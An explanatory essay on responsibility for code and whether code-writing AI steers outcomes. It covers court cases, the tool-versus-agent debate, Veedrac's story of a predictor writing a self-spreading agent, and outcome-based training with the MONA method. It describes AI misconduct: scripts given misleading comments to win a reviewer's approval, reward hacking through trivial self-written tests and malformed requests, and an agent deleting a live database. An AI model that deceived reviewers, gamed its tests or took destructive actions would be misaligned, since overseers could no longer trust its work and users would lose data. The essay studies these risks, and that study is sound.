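H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of why responsibility can stop like this in *Causation in the Law* (1959). According to *Causation Outside the Law*, they argued that the law relies on an everyday distinction between causes and "mere conditions". A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but people say the match caused it because the oxygen is always there. People tend to identify something abnormal or somebody's choice as the cause. If another person makes a free, deliberate and informed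 choice to bring about the harm, that choice normally breaks the causal chain from whatever came earlier. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports both principles, so they aren't just legal conventions.

The defence works well for some code. Suppose a programmer publishes the clean-up script as an example, and an engineer at another company reads it, understands it and deliberately runs it on a rival team's database. In that case, the programmer only wrote a script, and the engineer is the one who deleted the accounts.

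It works less well when the person who runs the code doesn't understand it. A reviewer who approves the line `storage_encrypted = true` without realising that it will make Terraform destroy the database has made a free choice but not an informed one. If the author knew what would happen and hoped the reviewer wouldn't notice, the reviewer is closer to being the author's tool. Criminal lawyers call a person in that position an innocent agent.

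When a pipeline starts the code, there may be no later choice. A program that compares error rates doesn't choose freely. The engineers who built the pipeline made their choices before the programmer wrote the change, so the pipeline is part of the background, like the oxygen in a fire. If the programmer also merges the change, no one else makes a decision between the writing of the change and its effect on the database.

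When a clock starts the script, nobody makes a new choice each night. Whose doing the deletions are depends on who set the schedule. If the author did, the case is the same as the pipeline. If another engineer scheduled the script and knew what it would do, the deletions are mainly that engineer's doing.

The clean-up script that started deleting active customers is a harder case. The phone app's developers didn't choose to delete anyone, so they didn't break the causal chain. But they failed to update the login dates, and that was the abnormal event, while the script ran as it did every night. Hart and Honoré would probably call that failure the cause. On Davidson's view, if the script's author also set the schedule, the author still deleted the customers, though unintentionally. I don't think these answers conflict, since the first explains why things went wrong and the second identifies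 whose action it was.

Feinberg disagreed with Hart and Honoré, arguing that the more predictable another person's act is, the less it breaks the causal connection, even if the act is voluntary. Suppose a company's reviewers approve 99 of every 100 changes. A programmer there can rely on the reviewers almost as much as on the pipeline.

Anscombe's example also contains a toolmaker, who is easy to overlook. The man who poisoned the source never touches the pump. He told the man at the pump everything, so by Hart and Honoré's rule the pumper made a free, deliberate and informed choice, and the pumper poisoned the household. Yet the man who supplied the poison had worked out what would follow from the deaths, and he acted to bring it about. He was steering the outcome through somebody else's choice. The toolmaker's defence can therefore succeed as an answer to "Who did it?" without showing that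 the toolmaker wasn't a planner, which is what the bounded-domain claim needs. (The same problem arises for AI systems that only propose plans.)

### Code in court

American courts considered this question in cases about the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Programmers who wanted to publish code emphasised that people can read it, while their opponents focused on what it does when it runs.

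Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Export rules counted this as sending the software abroad, which required a licence. The government let him export a printed book chapter containing encryption code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. The text could be the same in both, but the electronic copy was easier to run.

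The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that source code has "both an expressive feature and a functional feature". The lower court had thought the function overshadowed the expression. The appeal judges disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. They added that courts should consider the code's function when deciding how far the government may regulate it. They sent the case back without deciding whether Junger could post his programs.

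The program in the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had more obvious victims. A Norwegian teenager and two other people wrote DeCSS, which removed the encryption that film studios used to prevent people from copying DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program alongside an article about it, and eight studios sued. Corley's lawyers compared code to a blueprint or a recipe.

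The judges accepted that code can be speech but rejected the comparison to a recipe. A recipe produces nothing until a cook understands it, decides to use it and cooks. Code may need only a click, and the judges held that this "momentary intercession of human action" didn't turn a program into pure speech. They compared a ban on posting DeCSS to a ban on selling skeleton keys, some of which have slogans on them. The ban would apply because the keys open locks, regardless of the slogans.

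They also quoted the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, on the toolmaker's defence. Kaplan agreed that a program causes harm only if someone uses it, but he reasoned that so many people wanted to get past such protections, and copies spread so easily online, that "the only rational assumption" was that people would use it. This is close to Feinberg's argument about expectable acts. Kaplan acknowledged that legal causation involves policy judgements, and the court was deciding whether Corley could post the program, not whether he had copied any films. The ruling is good evidence that a click adds very little human judgement, but weaker evidence about how much a reviewer adds by spending an afternoon reading the code.

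*Vartuli*, an earlier case the court discussed, shows that a person who carries out every step may still use little judgment. The defendants sold a program called Recurrence that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Customers had to place the trades themselves, but the sellers told them to follow the program "with no second-guessing". The *Vartuli* court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the program as marketed, because the sellers intended customers to obey it mechanically. It accepted that the signals might well be speech to a customer who treated them as advice.

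European legislators have distinguished between a program's text and its execution. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, and it lists software as a product. As corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

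The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that software can cause damage "through its execution". It treats "the mere source code of software" as information, like an e-book, and therefore not as a product. But a file that controls a 3D printer or a lathe counts as a product, because a fault in the file can cause a defect in a physical object. The law also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into something it sells, the company can be liable for a defect in the software, but the volunteer who wrote the code isn't.

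This is liability without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to prove what the programmer intended or foresaw. Liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, given how they could reasonably be expected to use it. Priya's shop couldn't claim for its lost phone numbers, because the law compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. But someone whose family photos disappear because of a defective app could claim the cost of recovering them. If another company's mistake contributed to the loss, the app's manufacturer would still owe the customer the same amount, but might be able to recover some of it from the other company.

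## Does an AI that only writes code already steer outcomes?

Whether an AI that writes code is a planner depends on how it chooses what to write. Suppose a company asks an AI for a script that will cut its cloud bill. Thousands of different scripts would answer the request. If the AI chooses one by predicting what each would do to the company's systems, it is steering those systems, even if it only produces text.

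### Three ways to choose a script

Let x stand for any script the AI could write. Here are three designs for choosing x:

```
Predictor:         the x with the highest P(x)
Rating maximizer:  the x with the highest S(x)
Planner:           the x with the highest E[U(W(x))]
```

P(x) is the probability that x would follow a request like this one, given the text the AI learned from. Language models start out as predictors, but in use they often pick at random among the more likely texts. S(x) is the score a judge, a person or another program, gives x after reading it.

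In the planner's formula, W(x) is the world after x has run, U scores that world, and E averages the scores over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If U counts only savings, a script with a 90% chance of saving $40,000 and a 10% chance of saving nothing scores 0.9 × $40,000 = $36,000.

With invented numbers, three of the possible scripts might compare like this:

| Script | P(x) | S(x), out of 10 | Expected saving in a year |
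|---|---|---|---|
| Delete disks that no server uses | 20% | 6 | $12,000 |
| Turn off test servers at night | 8% | 9 | $36,000 |
| Delete backups more than a day old | 1% | 2 | $108,000 |

The predictor writes the disk script because programmers have published so many scripts like it. The rating maximizer writes the night script because the judge rates it highest. The planner writes the backup script if its U depends only on the bill, since such a U gives backups no value.

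A better U changes the planner's choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will need an old backup during the year, and that not having it would cost $2 million. The backup script has a 90% chance of working and would save $120,000 if it did. Counting the possible loss, it scores 0.9 × ($120,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000) = −$72,000, so the planner writes the night script instead. With either U, the planner produces only text, but it chooses that text for its effect on the company.

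The rating maximizer's formula has no term for the world, but its choices can still depend on outcomes if the judge considers them. An engineer who gives the backup script 2 out of 10 has probably imagined the company needing a backup. If the judge rates every script by forecasting its effects, then S(x) is the judge's estimate of E[U(W(x))], and the rating maximizer picks the script that a planner with the judge's forecasts and goals would pick. This wouldn't happen with a judge who cared only about neat layout, but few companies would pay for the scripts that judge rated highest.

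The judge's mistakes also affect which script gets written. Suppose another version of the backup script has the same commands but begins with the comment "removes redundant copies". If the judge trusts the comment and rates this version 10, the rating maximizer writes it. Picking the highest score is enough to find the text that the judge most overrates, so the maximizer doesn't need a goal of deceiving anyone.

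Past outcomes influence even the predictor's code. Scripts that delete disks are common because programmers wanted lower bills and shared what worked, so a predictor that imitates those programmers reproduces choices they made by comparing results. But it doesn't compare results itself. If the cloud provider introduced a large fee for deleting disks, a planner given this information would switch scripts at once, while the predictor might keep writing the old one until enough people had published something else.

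### A tool that reports instead of acting

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a proposal much like the bounded-domain claim. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique. Karnofsky complained that the institute took for granted that an AGI would be an agent, and he thought a "tool" would be much safer.

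His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Drivers can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In simplified code, the difference between a tool and an agent is one line:

```python
best = max(actions, key=predicted_score)
report(best)      # a tool does this
execute(best)     # an agent does this instead
```

The first line picks the action with the highest predicted score, so both versions contain a planner. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate choosing an action from executing it, and then leave out the execution. He distinguished such a tool from an "oracle", an AI that people confine to answering questions but that has its own goals and so might have a reason to mislead them. He argued that a tool has no overarching "want" and so no reason to trick anyone, though it might misunderstand a question.

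Karnofsky expected this to be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because nearly all the software he knew of could run this way. He also answered some obvious objections. A tool that needed more data could explain what it wanted to collect and why, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked. Some people might build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals, but he thought the response should be security measures to stop them, since anyone that reckless would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe.

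Karnofsky's proposal that an AI report a recommended action without executing it is strongest when carrying out the recommendation takes work. A driver who spends an hour following a route can see if it leads into a lake. When the report is a script, the company can already run it, and the execution step that Karnofsky left out is just a start command.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, soon replied. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) summarizes his reply as saying that a tool AI is hard to build and that it isn't obviously how AGI should or will develop. Yudkowsky argued that much of the difficulty of building one lies in the "report" step, which sounds simple. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its full reason may be a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence as a cure, people may be unable to check that the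 resulting protein will do what the AI predicts. Its designers could require plans that people understand, but then the AI would select plans partly for their effect on people's beliefs.

Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents*. The best plan for a large goal might be to "type this sequence of commands", which tells a reader almost nothing about the result. People would have to rely on the AI's summary, so the rule for writing good summaries would matter as much as an agent's goals. A rule that favours summaries people like could put a disastrous plan at the top of the list with a pleasant description. The relabelled backup script is a small example of this. The problem is much worse with Armstrong's AI than with an ordinary program, because his AI is superintelligent and can search through almost every possible summary. He still considered a tool slightly safer than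 a free agent.

Yudkowsky pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A computer reassigns memory, a car corrects a skid and a trading program sends orders without showing anyone a list of options. This is a good answer to the claim that software naturally makes suggestions. It is weaker evidence that future AI will plan and act by itself, because a skid controller, like Terraform, mostly follows fixed rules and doesn't compare possible outcomes.

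### Why tools might become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a safe tool AI wouldn't last, because agents would be more useful and more intelligent.

The first reason is economic. Suppose an AI takes 30 minutes to write a change and a person takes 30 minutes to review it. Making the AI infinitely fast only halves the total. But once the AI takes one minute, dropping the review cuts the time from 31 minutes to one, so better AI makes it more tempting to remove the person. Gwern sees Knight Capital's losses as an unsurprising result of this pressure, since a fast trading firm can't keep many people in the loop, and those people may then be slow to find a fault. The reviewer can also become less useful. In chess played by teams of people and computers, Gwern writes, people at first improved on the computer's choices, but by around 2007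 human errors, including clicking the wrong move, increasingly decided games.

Gwern adds that users want to arrive, not just get directions. Likewise, a company that asks for a money-saving script wants the lower bill. Gwern acknowledges that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift. The Market Access Rule, for example, adds a control that traders would rather skip, although that control is an automatic check, not a person.

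Gwern considers the second reason more important. An AI that can act can choose which data to study, run an experiment, look something up or spend longer on a hard part. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by taking no other actions, so with enough experience it should perform at least as well. This argument doesn't settle whether the gain in performance is worth the risk.

The gain from feedback is large for code. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models wrote far more deployable templates once they could see error messages and try again. A tool that never runs anything doesn't get those messages unless a person keeps pasting them in, doing by hand what an agent would do itself.

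### Planning about a case that isn't real

In September 2021 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an online discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo suggested that some work is broadly "solving intellectual problems" and not achieving outcomes in the world. He thought an AI might become far better than people at mathematics, for example, without having any goals about the world. Yudkowsky answered that every AI output has effects, and that if those effects can be dangerous, labeling the problem as intellectual in a code comment doesn't help.

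That reply is true but doesn't show much by itself. A weather forecast can empty a beach even though the forecaster didn't choose it for that purpose. Ngo's more careful version depends on the difference between having an effect and being chosen to produce it. He imagined a system that receives a goal and a situation, which might be invented, and works out a plan that would reach the goal there. Such a system reasons about consequences, but it doesn't choose its words in order to get something done.

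The cloud bill shows what the difference amounts to. Ngo's system would compare W(x), the company after x has run, and ignore whether anyone will run x. Another system might compare the results of handing x over, which depend on the probability that the reader runs it. Suppose U counts only the bill and gives a script zero if nobody runs it:

| Script | Score if it runs | Chance the reader runs it | Score if handed over |
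|---|---|---|---|
| Night script | $36,000 | 95% | $34,200 |
| Backup script, plainly labelled | $108,000 | 20% | $21,600 |
| Backup script, "removes redundant copies" | $108,000 | 90% | $97,200 |

Ngo's system rates the two backup scripts equally because the comment has no effect once the script runs, so the system gains nothing from misleading anyone. The other system is steering the reader as well as the servers, so it rates the script with the misleading comment much higher.

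Yudkowsky accepted that Ngo's system was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But he doubted that training would reliably produce it, since training a system on imaginary cases doesn't ensure that its goals will concern only those cases. He also thought the danger came mainly from the structure of planning. If someone describes the real company to Ngo's system, it produces a plan for the real company, even though nothing inside the system has changed. In the table, it would still recommend deleting the backups.

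He put the remaining gap at one line of outer code, and with scripts that is literally true:

```sh
./planner "cut our cloud bill" > plan.sh
./planner "cut our cloud bill" | sh
```

The first command saves the planner's script in a file. The second passes it to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A reader of the discussion objected that a loaded gun is also one trigger pull from killing someone, and that explaining how guns kill would be more informative. This is fair, and the explanation here is that the planner has already done the difficult part by finding commands that will change the company in a particular way, and running them takes very little skill.

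Ngo also asked whether training could tilt a system towards spending 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who carry out its plans. Yudkowsky replied that 1% could be lethal in a very capable system. In his view, people care about the difference between "doing the task" and "influencing the operators", but to the planner both are just steps towards the goal. He granted that a safe planner is easy to build if its advice can be useless, and gave the example of a one-line program that prints "go save the world". He thought the danger grew with the difficulty of finding a plan. He considered writing code for new AI systems one of the especially dangerous tasks, more so than designing microscopic machines.

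### How hard does the task have to be?

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon tries to explain Yudkowsky's view through a partly fictionalised conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth. They imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Many of the workable plans would involve gathering money, equipment and influence, because those help with almost any large project. Most ways of gathering them would ignore things people value. This is true of the list even if nobody carries out a plan, so an AI that only outputs plans has the same problem.

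Raemon doubts that a researcher reading the list could always recognise the bad plans and reject them, and adds that the researcher might have to read a great many plans to find a good one. If one plan in 10,000 were acceptable and each took ten minutes to check, finding it would take about 1,700 hours on average. For the cloud bill, the researcher might only need to reject the backup script and read the next one.

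In the comments, Ngo asked readers to replace "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, since programs do that without seeking money or influence. He was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. But the argument has the same form in both cases, so we can't use it to tell where between them the danger starts. Ngo hoped that some very useful tasks fall on the safe side.

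Another commenter replied that programmers can describe a chess program's whole search space and confine the program to it. This explains why chess is a bounded domain better than the fact that a chess program only outputs moves. The program's W(x) is a board position, and no legal move can delete a backup. An AI that writes scripts also outputs only text, but its scripts can do anything the company's computers can do with the available credentials. The bounded-domain claim seems plausible because of the comparison with chess, but ordinary programming lacks the feature that makes chess bounded.

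That doesn't settle how dangerous a coding AI is, because most programming tasks are more like the cloud bill example than like taking over the galaxy. Ngo's question of where to draw the line remains unanswered, and intuitions about which tasks count as "difficult" aren't a good substitute for an answer.

### A predictor that writes an agent

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story meant to show that even the predictor, which has looked like the safest design so far, can be dangerous.

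The AI in the story is a very capable text predictor with no wants of its own. It has no memory between answers, and each step of its thinking is worth perhaps ten seconds of a person's. It doesn't know who is using it, or on what computer. Its user begins with a line describing a conversation with a smart, helpful, concise and truthful language model, then asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model offers a short shell script. In simplified Python, it does this:

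```python
for idea in ask_model("List ways to get the most paperclips by tomorrow."):
    program = ask_model("Write code that carries out this idea: " + idea)
    run(program)
```

The first line prompts the model for ideas and goes through them one at a time. The second prompts the model to turn each idea into a program, and the third runs that program without showing it to anyone.

The model wrote the script because it was a plausible continuation of the conversation, not because it wanted paperclips or freedom. A helpful assistant who knew that language models can write programs might well suggest such a script. But once it is running, the script is a crude agent with a goal.

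Veedrac gives two endings. In the one presented as real, the user reads the script and decides not to run code with such open-ended effects. In the other, the user runs it. The script might crash, or it might place a dozen orders and send thousands of emails. In the worst case, some copies of the model infer from their instructions that they are parts of a badly organised project. They write programs that coordinate the others, spread to more machines and improve themselves until the system is powerful enough to end the world.

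The first part of the story makes a strong point about the bounded-domain claim: a model that doesn't plan can write text that does a planner's work when run, so showing that the model has no goals doesn't show that its programs have none. Veedrac uses "optimality" for how close an answer comes to the best possible one, and argues that very good answers to broad questions will sometimes include dangerous mechanisms, with agents as the means by which those answers do damage.

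The worst ending requires much more. Someone has to run the script on a machine with network access, and probably with a way to pay for things. The model has to write programs that mostly work without anyone correcting them. Its copies also have to infer that they belong to one system and then coordinate. One commenter didn't see why a text predictor would start to reason about its own role in an agent. Veedrac answered that it needs no built-in self-awareness, because the script's prompts can describe the arrangement to each copy and a sensible continuation would take that into account. This explains how coordination might begin, but not why it would work well enough for the copies to take over a computer cluster, let alone the world.

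Another commenter observed that people were already building tools to run commands written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Veedrac intended a broader lesson than not running an AI's code. In the story, code is just an especially quick and precise way for text to affect the world. When the user forbids scripts, the model gives advice about a paperclip factory instead, and that also turns out to be dangerous.

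Ngo thought the post read "more like a story than an argument". He took it to claim that agency is independent of the ability to find good solutions, and he objected to that. He argued that an agent has to think while it carries out a plan, and that it is misleading to imagine agency coming in only after all the thinking is done. He accepted that one line might separate an adviser from an agent in the extreme case, but thought this would confuse people about realistic systems. Veedrac replied that the model in the story doesn't make a complete plan in advance. It produces one step at a time, taking account of what has happened so far, and being able to produce a good next step is different from carrying it out. Ngo then said he hadn't read the post particularly carefully and might have misunderstood it, though he thought his concerns still applied.

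Coding agents, which came into wide use after this exchange, partly support both Veedrac and Ngo. A typical agent is a language model inside a fairly simple loop that runs the model's command, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next command. Veedrac was right that the loop can be simple while the model supplies the skill, but much of the useful thinking happens during the work, as Ngo said, in response to results that weren't available beforehand. Without the loop, the same model is less capable because it has to guess those results.

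### Can the reader stop reading?

If people reliably carry out an AI's plans, the AI can act through them much as it acts through its equipment. Gwern describes drivers as "appendages" of Google Maps because many people follow its routes and change the traffic by doing so. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about an AI that designs DNA sequences. He thought it hardly matters to safety whether the AI emails a sequence to the laboratory itself or a person copies it from the screen into an email.

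One objection to the machinery argument is that people, unlike laboratory equipment, can refuse to carry out a plan. If the first step is to persuade the operator that paperclips are the most important thing in the world, the operator can stop reading and throw the plan away. Supporters of the argument answer that a competent planner would foresee this and propose a plan that the operator would accept.

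That answer assumes the planner considers how the operator will react. Ngo's hypothetical planner doesn't, so it may well print the objectionable step openly. But its users would probably complain, and its developers would then train it to write plans that people approve of. How much this training improves the plans, rather than just their appearance, depends on how well the people judging them can tell the difference.

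Code is also harder to stop than most plans. Armstrong imagines a plan to kill people one after another by name. Its human operators would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop, so a tool scored on results would prefer plans that nobody will want to interrupt until it is too late. A script doesn't need to avoid suspicion while it runs, because the operator who approves it may have no time to stop it. Preventing harm then depends on whether the operator understands what the script will do before approving it.

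The machinery argument therefore holds for only some readers. An engineer who works out what the backup script deletes and refuses to run it changes the outcome. A reviewer who approves almost everything adds little more than delay. When a pipeline runs the AI's code automatically, there is no reader who could refuse to run it.

### The 2012 predictions in 2026

In 2023, when chatbots were popular and coding agents were rare, Karnofsky's prediction looked fairly good. An answer in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited him with roughly foreseeing generative AI, but said Gwern's prediction was winning out because companies were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. On another forum's copy of the question, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a commenter called both sides "fairly wrong" because single systems were much more general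 than the tool camp would have expected, yet "extremely non-agentic".

For software, that last judgement is out of date. Companies now routinely let coding agents work for long stretches. When Claude emptied a developer's live database in July 2026, it had run the command itself. Gwern's economic argument has held up well here, and so has the argument that acting makes an AI more capable. The people who chose agents mostly wanted working software without having to paste in every error message. They didn't need to be reckless or hungry for power, as in Karnofsky's account of why anyone would build an agent.

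Parts of Karnofsky's proposal still apply. Developers can still separate a model's output from the step that executes it, and many coding agents can ask for approval before running a command. His suggestion that people drop review steps once trust is established is close to how many companies have behaved. But he expected a tool to calculate scores for its options and show users why the best one scored highest. A language model doesn't normally produce code that way, and its explanation may not match how it produced the code.

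Yudkowsky was right that useful AI wouldn't remain only an adviser. His warnings about danger are harder to judge because they concern systems more capable than any that existed in 2012 or 2021. One commenter on the 2023 question noted that chatbots already interpreted most requests with common sense, whereas earlier warnings had featured an AI that floods a workshop after being told to fill a cauldron. Unlike a planner that counted only the bill, today's models would usually understand that "cut our cloud bill" doesn't mean "delete the backups". The same commenter still considered deception and the pursuit of power serious concerns. Common sense about what people want doesn't rule those out, because a system has to understand what its judge wants to write a convincing comment on the wrong script.

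Most coding models now combine the three designs. They begin as predictors, and developers then train them on people's ratings and often on the results of running their code. How much such a model steers outcomes when it writes a script depends on what that later training rewarded.

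## What changes when an AI is trained on the results of running its code?

Training on results favours whatever code gets good results, whether or not the model predicted those results. For coding models, the results usually come from automatic tests, which finish quickly and don't need a person to read the code.

### How test results become training

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how trainers usually build the tasks. They find a bug in a public software project that somebody has already fixed, restore the project to its state before the fix, and keep the tests that fail without the fix and pass with it. Training then repeats this loop:

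1. The model receives the bug report and a copy of the project in a sandbox.
2. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops.
3. The trainers' software runs the tests on whatever the model has left behind.
4. The software turns the test results into a reward, which is just a number.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely.

Trainers calculate the reward in different ways. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a model, gives 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for the tens or hundreds of commands along the way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward equal to the share of tests that pass. The tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) also give partial credit, but the reward drops to zero if the model breaks anything that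 worked before.

In the last step, the algorithm often compares several attempts at the same task. *CodeMidas* (2026) uses such a method. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two of them pass, for an average reward of 0.25. The two passing attempts score 0.75 above the average and the other six score 0.25 below it. The algorithm makes everything the model did in the two passing attempts more likely, including any useless commands. If one of those attempts passed only because the model weakened a test, the algorithm makes weakening tests more likely too.

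This is outcome-based training, in which the reward depends on what happened after the output was used or run. The model doesn't have to be a planner to learn from it. Of the three designs for choosing a script, it may still be closest to the predictor, but the training algorithm has compared the results of many attempts, so the model's probabilities now partly reflect what worked. The trading programs acquired their strategies in much the same way, without anyone having written them.

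### From the sandbox to real users

When the tests run in a sandbox, the trainers discard the environment that the code changed. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has also trained its coding model, Composer, in production, starting in March 2026 according to Daily Dose of DS's *RL course part 13*. Cursor collects users' interactions with the current model and turns them into rewards, based for example on whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied message afterwards. It then updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports a comparison in which the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

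Users' reactions are useful because users can notice problems that no test covers. But rewarding a model based on those reactions also trains it to influence users. The comment "removes redundant copies" on the backup script would not affect the result of a sandbox test, but it could raise a reward that depends on whether a user keeps the script.

Neither kind of reward covers effects as slow as the clean-up script's deletion of active customers.

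Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Cursor calls the problem "especially acute" in production, where the model can exploit any part of the system that collects the rewards. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) describes an example involving Cursor's model Composer, which has to produce a request in a fixed format to edit a file or run a command. Cursor originally left malformed requests out of the training data, so they couldn't earn a bad reward, and Composer learned to produce them on hard tasks. This left the users who had asked for help worse off, but the training data didn't include their experience.

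### Rating the step instead of the result

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for process-based training, in which trainers rate each output before its consequences occur. The system divides a task into steps that people can understand and supervise directly. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, although they had never seen it done. Similarly, a trainer could read the clean-up script's deletion line and judge it without running it.

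Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that some results, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, arrive too late to train on. They also argued that if trainers reward a measurement, a capable enough AI will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also explained why developers tend to end up with outcome-based training. On any single measure, developers can almost always improve a system by training all of it together on the final result, as happened with image recognition and language. They hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist this by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. A commenter asked why the system's owners would keep that rule when they could get better results without it. As the commenter feared, training for coding has mostly become outcome-based, although *CodeMidas* mentions some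 research on rating an agent's individual actions.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes initially thought the word "process" was close to a trick, because each step an AI prints is itself the result of hidden thinking, so rating the steps still means rating results. After a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who had explained the idea to him, Byrnes concluded that its core is a rule against passing any training signal back through a period in which real actions play out.

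Suppose an AI thinks for an hour in isolation and then proposes a command to run on a server. Usually the command runs. Occasionally the trainers stop before running it, judge how good it looks, and adjust the model accordingly. The adjustment applies only to the hour of thinking since the previous command. The AI can act in the real world, but its training never rewards it for what its actions achieved. If one command happens to give it access to more machines, and this helps it later, the training doesn't make it more likely to seek such access.

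### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into an algorithm called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" and tested it at Google DeepMind. The algorithm is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through two or more steps that only work together, such as writing a weak test and then writing code that passes it.

Three formulas show what training makes the model maximize when it chooses its first action:

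```
(1) Ordinary training:   r(s1, a1) + E[ γ r(s2, a2) + γ² r(s3, a3) + ... ]
(2) Myopic training:     r(s1, a1)
(3) MONA:                rI(s1, a1) + rA(s1, a1)
```

s1 is the situation at the first step, a1 is the action the model takes, and r is the reward for that step. E is again an average, this time over the ways the rest of the task could go. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The same formulas apply at every later step, with that step treated as the first.

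Formula 2 leaves out all later rewards, so training on it gives a model no incentive to set up a trick that would raise its reward later, or to do useful preparation. MONA brings back some foresight by adding the overseer's approval, rA, to the immediate reward, rI. The overseer can be a person or another program, and the approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

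*MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) contrasts "foresight-via-optimization" in ordinary training with "foresight-via-reward" in MONA. In ordinary training, the algorithm discovers which early actions lead to high rewards later, even when nobody understands why. In MONA, an early action earns credit for its later usefulness only if the overseer expects it to be useful.

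Take the function that converts a shop's phone numbers to the international format. A model first writes ten tests and then writes the function, whose reward is the share of those tests it passes. With invented rewards and γ equal to 1, the model's options might look like this:

| Tests | Overseer's rating of the tests | Expected reward for the function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: ten numbers already in the right format | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
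| Thorough: ten numbers as customers typed them | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training maximizes the total, so it favours the trivial tests. The function can then return every number unchanged and get full marks. At the first step, MONA compares only the ratings, so it favours the thorough tests. At the second step, it trains the model to pass as many of them as possible. The total is lower, but the function works for about half of the numbers that customers typed.

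The overseer gives the same ratings under ordinary training and MONA. Under ordinary training, the overseer's preference for thorough tests is worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 the model gains by making its second step easy. Under MONA, any preference is enough. But if the overseer mistakenly preferred the trivial tests, MONA would reinforce those too.

The paper's Theorem 3.1 states this in terms of incentives, where a model has an incentive to control something if its action can change the reward by changing that thing. Under ordinary training, a model choosing an action has an incentive to control every state and reward from then until the end of the task, but under MONA it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces the paths by which an action can affect the reward that training maximizes, and under MONA none of them runs through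 later steps.

The model still has an incentive to make its action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also concerns what the training rewards, so it can't rule out that a model picks up long-term aims in some other way.

### The same test, ten times

The experiment on writing tests and code used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with 649 short Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Another copy of Gemini rated the tests. A test earned full marks if its input was valid and its expected answer was correct, but the ratings did not measure how well the ten tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test ratings had a tenth of the weight of this reward. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to be a bad programmer,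 which left it room to improve.

After 300 to 400 rounds of training, both versions of the model were writing better code, but the one with ordinary training was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalizing the words in a string, its tests contained only single words and an empty string, while the MONA version also tried whole sentences. By about round 500, the ordinary version was typically writing one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its work amounted to this:

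```python
assert sort_list([1, 2, 3, 4, 5]) == [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]   # ten times

def sort_list(A):
    return A
```

The list in the test is already in order, so a function that returns it unchanged passes. Writing `return A` instead of `return sorted(A)` also saves eight characters, worth 0.016. The MONA version wrote `sorted(A)`. The ordinary version later settled on repeating a test ten times and returning a constant, which passes without using the input.

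The researchers trained ten models with each method. On average, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA's code did better on tests that neither version had seen. Both versions tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The ratings ignored coverage, so MONA's advantage came from not rewarding the model for making its tests trivial, rather than from encouraging thorough ones.

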